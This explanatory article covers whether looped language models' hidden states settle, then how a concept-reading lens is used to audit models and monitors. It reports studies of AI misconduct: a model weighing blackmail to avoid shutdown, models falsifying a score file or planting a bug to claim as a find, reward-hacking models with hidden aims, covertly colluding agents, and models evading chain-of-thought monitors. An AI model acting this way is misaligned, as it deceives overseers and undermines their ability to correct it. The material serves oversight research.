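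When the state settles, attention patterns settle too, since a small change in the state can cause only a limited change in attention. But attention patterns can look settled while the state is still changing. Ouro's attention patterns stayed very similar over the first eight loops and drifted only later.

Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some of Huginn's states circle in an orbit or slide steadily in one direction, rather than settling or drifting in the usual way. Blayney and colleagues searched the whole GSM8K test set for such states and found them in about 0.02 per cent of tokens, or 0.14 per cent when a long system prompt gave the model a persona. With the persona prompt, 2.8 per cent of the problems contained at least one such token. These figures are rough because Blayney and colleagues set the detection thresholds by eye.

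### Why feeding the input back in helps

The made-up loop settles at 2 because it halves the state each time, which also halves any difference in where the state started. If it kept the whole state and added 1, the state would go from 10 to 11 to 12 and never stop. Blayney and colleagues describe a looped model in the same terms, following *Parcae*'s designers:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Be+\mathcal R(x_t,e)$$

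Here $e$ is the input, which the model receives again in every loop, and $\mathcal R$ is everything in the block that isn't linear. Without $\mathcal R$, the state settles if the *spectral radius* of $A$ is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among $A$'s eigenvalues, the factors by which $A$ stretches or shrinks certain directions. In the one-number example, it is 0.5.

A model without input injection carries its state forward unchanged, so $A$ is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. With injection, a learned matrix combines the state with the input, and its usual starting values put the spectral radius below 1. Training does not necessarily raise it. In three ordinary models that researchers had converted to loops, the spectral radius after training was between 0.45 and 0.52.

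This theory doesn't explain the difference between Huginn and Ouro, because its equation doesn't apply to models that normalise the state itself, as both do. The evidence on that difference comes from Blayney and colleagues, who tried the normalisation schemes of several looped models in untrained 12-layer networks, with and without input injection. None of the networks settled without injection, and most settled with it, but Ouro's scheme stayed unstable. Using untrained networks isolates the effect of the design, but training could change how a model behaves.

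*Parcae* presents a design that limits $A$ to keep states from growing out of control. To test stability more directly, Blayney and colleagues replaced $A$ in a 140-million-parameter version with a single number, trained copies with different values, and capped training at 16 loops. At 0.25, the states and prediction quality remained steady far beyond 16 loops, while at 1, the states kept growing and the predictions got worse. Since the training recipe was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that instability causes the failure at higher loop counts, at least in small models.

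### How still is still enough?

No measured state stops changing completely, so researchers have to choose a threshold for calling it settled. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) count a token as settled from the first loop after which every observed relative change $\delta_r$ is below 2 per cent.

By this standard, tokens in the same text settled at different loops in Huginn, and some later tokens settled before earlier ones. A token's position was only weakly related to when it settled (rank correlation 0.14). A whole text therefore doesn't settle at a single loop, and an average over tokens can hide some that are still changing. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller model, with about 135 million parameters. The typical token settled well before the average number of loops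 used in training, while a minority were still changing at that point.

A token also settles faster when the tokens before it have already settled. *FlyingStart* (2026) compares two ways of running Huginn. In the first, each loop attends to earlier tokens' states from the same loop. In the second, every loop attends to earlier tokens' states from their last loop. After 10 loops, the distance between a new token's state and its final state was 22 per cent of the final state's size with the first method and 7.4 per cent with the second.

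A small step doesn't always mean that little movement remains. If each step is half as long as the one before, a step of 2 per cent of the state's length is followed by steps that add up to at most another 2 per cent. If each is 98 per cent as long as the one before, the remaining steps add up to 98 per cent, provided they all point the same way. The 2 per cent threshold is therefore good evidence that the state has nearly settled only where the steps shrink quickly.

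The relative change can also shrink simply because the state is growing. Suppose the state gets 10 units longer in every loop without changing direction. After about 50 loops, the relative change falls below 2 per cent, although the state still moves 10 units per loop. The cosine between successive states is even less useful here, since it equals 1 from the start. In one type of untrained network without input injection, Blayney and colleagues found that the cosine suggested convergence only because the states had grown so long that each layer's contribution barely changed their direction. Huginn normalises its state at every layer, so growth can't explain why its tokens meet the 2 per cent threshold.

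Other stopping rules look at the path the state takes. Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied a GPT-2-sized model with three separate looped sections. The steps $\Delta_r=h^{(r)}-h^{(r-1)}$ shrank within 5 to 10 loops, but each one typically turned 50 to 60 degrees away from the last. A rule based on step length alone can stop while the state is still circling. They therefore proposed measuring how much the step itself changes:

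$$a_r=\|\Delta_r-\Delta_{r-1}\|$$

Their rule stops the model when $a_r$ stays below a threshold for two loops in a row. With loose thresholds, it preserved prediction quality, as the KL rule did, but took less time because it didn't decode the state after every loop. The step-length rule made the predictions clearly worse.

That is a good reason to use the rule to save time, but the rule doesn't test for a fixed point. If a state moves the same distance in the same direction in every loop, $a_r$ is zero and the rule stops the model, although the state would never settle. The experiment also shows that the output doesn't always settle before the state does. In the runs where the step-length rule did badly, the state's steps fell below the threshold when more loops would still have improved the predictions.

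One design makes convergence of the state part of the model's definition. In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, an ordinary transformer makes a first guess and a smaller looped network $\mathcal T$ refines it until

$$\frac{\|\mathcal T(y,y_0)-y\|}{\|y\|}<\varepsilon$$

or until it reaches a maximum number of steps. Here $y_0$ is the first guess and $y$ the current state. The unembedding reads $y$ directly, without closing layers in between, so an observer could decode every step. The rule checks the state rather than the output, but it is still a threshold on a relative change, and slow convergence can fool it in the same way.

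### A test that needs no threshold on the state

If a model's states have settled, replacing the states from earlier loops with those from the last loop should make little difference. In each loop, a model stores attention data for every token, which it uses when processing later tokens. Huang and colleagues test for settling by keeping only the data from the last loop and checking whether the model still works.

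Huginn passes this test, since *FlyingStart* reports that it solved 43.4 per cent of the first 500 GSM8K problems when it reused the last loop's data. That is one point less than with the data from all 32 loops, a difference within the noise. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work found that Ouro fails, with its accuracy on the same kind of problem collapsing even at the four loops it was trained on. The failure at four loops matters because most of Blayney and colleagues' evidence for drift comes from loops far beyond the fourth.

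Huang and colleagues also trained their own models and found that good answers in normal use did not show whether a model would still do well with only the last loop's data. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops solved 50.6 per cent of GSM8K problems in normal use, but 21.2 per cent under that restriction.

Two smaller tests suggest that the difference depends on how many loops training adjusts the model through. Both used models trained with five loops and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When training adjusted the model through all five loops, running it for 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25 per cent, and keeping only the last loop's data raised it by 21 per cent. When training adjusted it through only the last two loops, the increases were at most 2 and 3 per cent. This may be because adjusting only the last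 two loops can't tailor each loop to its place in a fixed sequence, so the model has to learn a step that works wherever it starts.

### Ouro after its fourth loop

A model whose states have really settled should give the same answers however long it runs. *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, a public data set on Hugging Face, records what happened when its creators ran the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro for up to 20 loops after training with four:

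| Loops | GSM8K problems solved | MATH-500 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 63.5% | 61.2% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 73.2% |
| 6 | 74.2% | 72.0% |
| 8 | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| 12 | 42.5% | 28.6% |
| 14 | 25.6% | 14.8% |
| 16 | 10.8% | – |
| 20 | 1.7% | – |

Accuracy peaked at the fourth loop, fell slowly until about the eighth and then collapsed. By loop 20, the model repeated itself instead of ending its replies. Someone who compared only loops 4 to 6 might conclude that the answers were nearly stable. The data set includes the hidden states after every loop, so researchers could check how the collapse relates to the drift. Its published summary covers only accuracy.

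*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. Ouro solved 76.9 per cent of GSM8K problems with two loops, 75.2 per cent with four and 58.2 per cent with eight. The peak therefore depends partly on how researchers run the test, but both sets of results show a clear loss by loop 8.

To find the cause, they trained small one-layer looped models on four-digit addition. If a model normalised only the inputs or outputs of each sublayer, its states grew until accuracy collapsed. If it also normalised the running state, the states stayed bounded but often converged to values that gave wrong answers. As a remedy, they added a training penalty on the spectral radius of the Jacobian from one loop's state to the next, and varied the number of loops at random. On addition, the resulting model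 stayed at 100 per cent accuracy however many loops it ran, and its states converged.

The remedy reduced Ouro's loss of accuracy with extra loops but didn't eliminate it. With it, GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent with four loops to 74.5 with eight, compared with a fall from 80.1 to 60.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. If Ouro had reached a good fixed point by loop 4, accuracy would not have fallen.

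The decline also depends on the task. Viakhirev and colleagues tested the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro on evaluating logic circuits, a task with a one-token answer and a 50 per cent chance of guessing right. Accuracy fell only from 64.2 per cent at loop 4 to 58.3 per cent at loop 32. It falls more on mathematics problems, perhaps because they require a long written reply in which small errors can build up from token to token, but the models also differ in size.

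### Output and state measured on the same inputs

Most of these studies measured either the output or the state, so the relationship between the two has to come from combining their results. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, measured both side by side. Their 7-billion-parameter coding models run the loops in parallel to save time. To make this possible, each loop after the first receives a token's own vector plus the previous loop's state for the token before it. In the version with four loops, they averaged these figures over 500 samples:

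| Loop | Distance the state moved | KL divergence from previous output | Cosine with previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 846 | 1.75 | −0.72 |
| 3 | 464 | 1.32 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 1,014 | 1.58 | 0.04 |

The output and the state changed together, and both changed least in loop 3. The negative cosines mean that the state partly reversed its previous step. Neither the state nor the output had settled, since even the smallest KL divergence is more than 2,000 times Huginn's threshold. The study therefore gives no example of a stable output while the internal state was still changing, and three loops are too few to establish a general relationship between the two.

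In these figures, the change in the output drops by only a quarter after loop 2 and then mostly recovers, although Yang, Guo and colleagues describe it as collapsing. They attribute the recovery to the last loop preparing the final prediction, not to further refinement. Models with more than two loops did perform worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the versions with one to four loops scored 43.0, 64.4, 27.6 and 22.4 per cent. Each ran with the number of loops it had trained on, so this isn't the same failure as Ouro's. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the one-token shift, which causes about the same mismatch in every loop while each additional loop helps less.

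Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the output and the state on the same inputs, in versions of Ouro from which they had removed the normalisation between loops. The entropy of the prediction rose from 0.8 bits after loop 1 to 12.5 after loop 2, which is close to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The length of the state never exceeded 2.021 times its value after loop 1. A large change in the output therefore doesn't require a large change in the state's length. But a state can reverse direction without getting longer, and a linear probe could no longer recover the right answer from the altered states, so their content had changed substantially.

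For Huginn, *FlyingStart* comes closer to comparing when the output settles with when the state settles. With same-loop attention, a new token took 17.9 loops on average to meet the KL rule, and after 10 loops the state was still 22 per cent from its final value. For the first 32 tokens after one GSM8K prompt, the study also tracked each state's distance from its end point and the loop at which the model would stop. One prompt is not enough to show how often the output settles well before the state.

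Ouro probably often has a stable top token while its internal state has not settled, but this is an inference from separate results. Wang and Reid found that the top token after loop 3 already matched the final one in 92 per cent of cases. The failure with the last loop's attention data suggests that the states had not settled by loop 4, and Blayney and colleagues saw them drift after that. These results come from different texts and partly from different model sizes, and no study tracked both the top token and the state for the same tokens.

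Blayney and colleagues' output measurements don't show whether a stable output means that the internal state has settled. They measured distances between states on GSM8K but used the logit lens on multiple-choice science questions, where they scored accuracy instead of how much the output changed from loop to loop.

### Settled on the wrong answer

Even when both the state and the output have settled, the answer can be wrong. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) separates two requirements: nearby states have to move towards the fixed point, and the fixed point has to depend on the input. A loop that halves its state and adds nothing meets the first requirement but not the second, because it ends at zero whatever the input.

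When Ouro ran without its normalisation, the entropy had fallen back from about 12 bits to 5.7 after 32 loops, and up to 83 per cent of the predictions were the same token. That token wasn't one of the two possible answers to the logic circuits, so accuracy stayed at zero. A convergence test based only on a repeated top token would have counted many of these predictions as converged.

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) describes a similar problem with the state. The researchers added noise of increasing strength to a looped model called LoopUS. Two of the middle strengths broke 71 to 89 per cent of its answers, but its states kept their normal length and its loop continued to contract. A monitor that checked only whether the loop was converging would have missed this. Confidence is not a reliable warning sign either, because with more noise LoopUS became less confident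 in its next token, while the Ouro models became more confident.

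## What can an inspector conclude from a silent concept reading?

An inspector usually wants to know more than whether a hidden state contains a word. They may want to know whether a model recognised a test, or whether it reported a figure while representing it as false. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes audits in which Anthropic's researchers used the J-lens to look for such things in their own models. The audits differ in how much the researchers knew beforehand and in whether they tested a reading by intervening on it.

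### A staged blackmail case

In the audit with the most thorough test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers already knew that this scenario sometimes leads models to attempt blackmail.

Before the model had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and "black" (the first piece of "blackmail") at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. Any reader of the emails would recognise the plot these words describe, so they don't show that the model was considering blackmail. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. These words are more informative because the prompt presented the situation as real.

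The researchers collected 28 words and word fragments of this kind, deleted their directions from the model's middle layers and ran each of six versions of the prompt 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. If the deletion had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling among the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000.

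Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model avoided blackmail, but not the only one, since it still declined in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds.

The reading added less than the intervention. In 71 per cent of the normal runs, the model's written reasoning already showed that it had recognised a test. The lens showed this earlier and gave the researchers directions to delete. Deleting 28 directions might also disturb the model in other ways, so deleting 28 unrelated ones would be a useful comparison. Another intervention gives some support. When the researchers suppressed a sparse-autoencoder latent whose J-lens words included "fake" and "suspicious", the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

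### "Manipulation" in a results file

The researchers report readings without interventions for Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the J-lens showed "manipulation". In another, it failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared when it changed course and "fake" when it wrote the word "add".

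The transcripts already showed what the model did. The readings suggest that it represented the edits as deceptive, which would matter in deciding whether it had made an honest mistake. But "manipulation" is also an ordinary term for processing data, and nobody removed the concept to see whether the model would still falsify the file.

A suspicious word can also have an innocent source. In a third task, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so. The word "hiding" appeared in the reading before the tool had returned anything, and the researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

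A reading can add more when the text doesn't show why the model responded as it did. When Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability news, an auditing program returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its reply and reported invented progress instead. The reply alone doesn't rule out that the model overlooked the results. But the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, so it more likely left them out because it had classified them as a trick.

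### Models with known hidden aims

Researchers can test the lens more directly on models trained to misbehave. Anthropic's researchers used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave 40 ordinary coding requests to versions from four stages of its training and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens's top ten. At the start of the reply, these words were almost absent in the version with no training related to cheating and common in the other three. They appeared even when the user only wanted a function to validate credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on.

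But the words were already common after the model had read synthetic documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. So they may reflect how readily the model represents cheating as a topic, not only an intention to cheat. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it.

Another model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during training, and to conceal this. For example, it tended to add chocolate to recipes. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared there for a version of the model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the model with the hidden aim.

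This is a clear difference, but the researchers knew which words to count. An inspector who didn't know them would have had to pick "reward" and "bias" out of a list that also contained "ai", "chat", "bot" and "prompt", and would usually have had no clean version of the model for comparison.

Neither experiment tested whether the words influenced behaviour, but a related one did. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. Afterwards, it behaved more honestly even without interruptions, and words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more common in its readings. On a test about admitting to a fabricated software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 ethics-related directions raised the score to 0.22. The same deletion left the original model's score at 0.25, so the rise was probably not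 due to general damage. On a second test, the deletion reversed only part of the improvement and also made the original model worse.

### From a reading to an alarm

To monitor many conversations, an inspector needs a rule for deciding which readings deserve attention. As a proof of concept, *Verbalizable Representations* scores test recognition with two words and 100 unrelated control words $c$:

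$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\big(\log p(\text{fictional})+\log p(\text{simulation})\big)-\tfrac1{100}\sum_{c}\log p(c)$$

The researchers averaged this score over the middle layers and compared it with results from natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in prose. The autoencoder method had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts as showing that the model recognised a test without saying so. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one in about 85 per cent of comparisons.

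That sounds good, but flagged positions are so rare that false alarms would dominate. Suppose a threshold catches 80 per cent of the flagged positions and 25 per cent of the others, which is roughly what such a score allows. It would then raise about 158 correct alarms and 23,450 false ones, so only about one alarm in 150 would be correct. (The autoencoders can also be wrong, so even "correct" means only that two methods agree.)

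The researchers also gave J-lens readings to an automated investigator, a language model that had to judge claims about six transcripts. On four, it did about as well as an investigator with autoencoder descriptions. In one of the other two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model under study replied in Russian. The autoencoder descriptions suggested that this model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no words related to Russia there, so the investigator concluded that no such representation existed. The absence of those words doesn't justify that conclusion, even if it was correct.

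### Agents that collude

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) uses the J-lens to look for secret cooperation between copies of a model. In the main experiments, four copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters, worked on a task together, and two of them had private instructions to collude.

Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had a word related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readings. When the researchers replaced the secret instructions with honest ones, the number fell to 33. Words for remorse, such as "regret", separated the two groups best, appearing in 51 readings with secret instructions and 3 with honest ones. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the words from the colluders' own readings. The words may also come partly from the secret instructions.

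A causal test used a card game in which one agent made casual remarks to signal whether the card count was negative, neutral or "hot", and its partner had to decode them. When the researchers swapped the partner's directions for "Negative" and "HOT", the share of negative hands that it read as hot rose from 2 to 30 per cent, and to 57 per cent with a stronger swap. Swapping random pairs of words had almost no such effect.

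This shows that the directions matter, but the ordinary-strength swap worked only one way. A true exchange should also have made the partner read hot hands as negative. After the swap, the partner read none of the 42 hot hands as negative, compared with 7 per cent before. The intervention may therefore have pushed the partner towards "hot" more than it exchanged the two counts.

To detect collusion without a word list, Molinari and Bettineschi look for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest. If $z_i(w)$ is word $w$'s share of agent $i$'s sparse decomposition, then for four agents

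$$g_{ij}=\sqrt{z_i(w)\,z_j(w)},\qquad r_{ij}=\Big[g_{ij}-\tfrac14\sum_{k\ne i,j}(g_{ik}+g_{jk})\Big]_+$$

where the final bracket turns negative values into zero. If "decode" has a share of 20 per cent in two agents and zero in the others, the pair scores 0.2. If all four agents have that share, the pair scores zero, because the word probably comes from the common task. The method averages these scores over words, layers and turns, and the highest-scoring pair determines how suspicious the whole run is.

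The table shows how often a run with collusion scored higher than one without, averaged over four models. Chance is 0.5.

| Scenarios | Shared-concept method | Probe trained on labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 0.921 | 0.993 |
| Card game | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Agents with different roles | 0.519 | 0.729 |

The method fails in the last row because honest agents with related roles also share concepts, and because it used only one observation of each agent. This seriously limits its use in any system that assigns different jobs to its agents. With four agents, the method also can't distinguish the colluding pair from the other two.

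### What continuous reading costs

Running a J-lens while a model writes is cheap if the word list is short. For a hidden state with $d$ entries and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, one full reading takes about $2d^2+2dV$ arithmetic operations. A model with $L$ layers needs about $24Ld^2$ operations per token, so reading $K$ layers adds

$$\frac{K(2d^2+2dV)}{24Ld^2}=\frac{K(d+V)}{12Ld}$$

For GPT-2 medium, the added computation is about 17 per cent for one layer and 87 per cent for five. An inspector who tracks only $C$ words can compute their directions in advance, which reduces the added computation to $KC/(12Ld)$, or 1.7 per cent for 1,000 words and five layers.

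An independent engineer who timed the lens on this model found that even very short lists slowed the model by about 1.2 per cent, because each extra operation takes some time to start. Full readings slowed it by less than the formula predicts, probably because the processor was handling only one text and had more spare capacity than a busy server would.

Tracking $C$ words at every layer of every loop would increase a looped model's computation by a fraction of about $C/(12d)$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. For 1,000 words and 2,048 entries, that is about 4 per cent. The fraction stays the same however many loops the model runs, because each extra loop adds both computation and readings.

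A short list also changes what a probability means. If the softmax covers only words about violence, their probabilities add up to 100 per cent even when the user asks about the weather. A monitor with a short list should use the words' scores instead of their probabilities.

### Astra's written reasoning

These methods attracted more attention in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can oversee the model through its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to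 violate security and safety restrictions.

The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra uses looped layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This is close to a confirmation, but Pachocki mentions only "architecture changes" in the statements Kahn quotes. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, noted after the release that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the report, though he thinks it is very likely true. Pachocki has promised more details.

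Looping doesn't by itself suppress written reasoning, as Raschka also points out, and neither do extra ordinary layers. A model that loops more may need to write fewer steps, but so may a larger model without loops. The decrease in Astra's monitorability is therefore not evidence that it loops, and looping alone would not explain it.

Inspectors lose important evidence when written reasoning becomes less informative, whatever the cause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Lens readings are a poor substitute for such written reasoning. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture*, who had worked with Huginn, expects loops to be easier to interpret than an equally deep ordinary model, but still considers them much worse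 for monitoring than a chain of thought because they yield separate tokens instead of connected sentences.

### Reading a looped model step by step

The evidence suggests a procedure for inspecting looped models, illustrated here with an invented case. A company screens job applications with a model that runs four loops. The model rejects an applicant and gives "limited experience" as the reason. The application gives a graduation year but not an age, and an inspector suspects that the model inferred the applicant's age and used it.

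Before looking at any readings, the inspector lists the words that will count, such as "old", "older" and "elderly", with their alternative spellings. A search through every layer, loop and position will almost always turn up some suspicious word, so a match with a list chosen afterwards would prove little.

The inspector also needs a matched control, in this case the same application with a later graduation year. Anthropic's researchers, for example, compared two messages that differed only in whether the user had taken 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. At the same later word, the J-lens showed "safe" for the first dose and "dangerous" for the second, so the dose must have caused the difference. Another control could mention older people in an irrelevant place, to show how much the mention alone raises the readings.

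The inspector then reads every layer in every loop, with a lens suited to each, and records scores and ranks as well as probabilities. If the model had several looped blocks, each would need its own readings. Here are made-up results for "older" at one middle layer, just before the decision:

| Loop | Score | Score in the control | Rank | Probability | Change of state since previous loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
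| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3,400 | under 0.01% | – |
| 2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 4 | 6% | 41% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 9 | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1,900 | 0.01% | 12% |

The graduation year clearly raises the score for "older" in loops 2 and 3. The probability of "older" falls by five-sixths between those loops, but its score hardly changes, so the scores of other words have probably risen. Someone who read only the last loop would have missed the concept.

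The last column, a separate measurement, shows that the state still changes by 12 per cent in the final loop, so it hasn't settled, even though the model's top token has been "reject" since loop 2. Readings from these four loops don't predict what a fifth would show.

So far, the inspector knows only that the model represented the concept. To test whether the model used it, the inspector swaps "older" and "younger" in loops 2 to 4, because later loops can undo a change made in only one loop. The inspector should run this test on many different applications rather than repeat it on the same one. Suppose the model accepts 35 of 100 previously rejected applications after the swap, but only 3 after equally strong swaps of unrelated words. The inspector should still try the age swap on accepted applications from younger people, because if the model doesn't reject more of them, the swap may simply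 make it more lenient.

If both tests succeed, the inspector can conclude that a direction the lens labels "older" influenced these decisions and that the written reason was incomplete. That doesn't establish that the model excludes people because of their age, because the direction may also carry related ideas, such as higher salary expectations. If no listed word had appeared, the inspector couldn't have concluded that age had no influence, because the model may use information that the lens doesn't show.

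### Could a model learn to avoid the lens?

An inspector who uses this procedure assumes that the model hasn't learned to keep relevant content out of the readings. In the tests described so far, models told to suppress a concept usually did so only partly. Training could have a stronger effect than an instruction. If a developer penalised suspicious readings during training, the readings might become rarer because the model had stopped misbehaving or because the lens no longer showed the misbehaviour, and an inspector couldn't tell which from the readings alone.

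The lens could also miss a behaviour even when the model is under no pressure to hide it. *Verbalizable Representations* warns that a harmful behaviour may become so well practised that it no longer passes through the J-space, as already happens with many routine language tasks. Anthropic's researchers therefore recommend using the J-lens to flag transcripts for review, but they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect misalignment.
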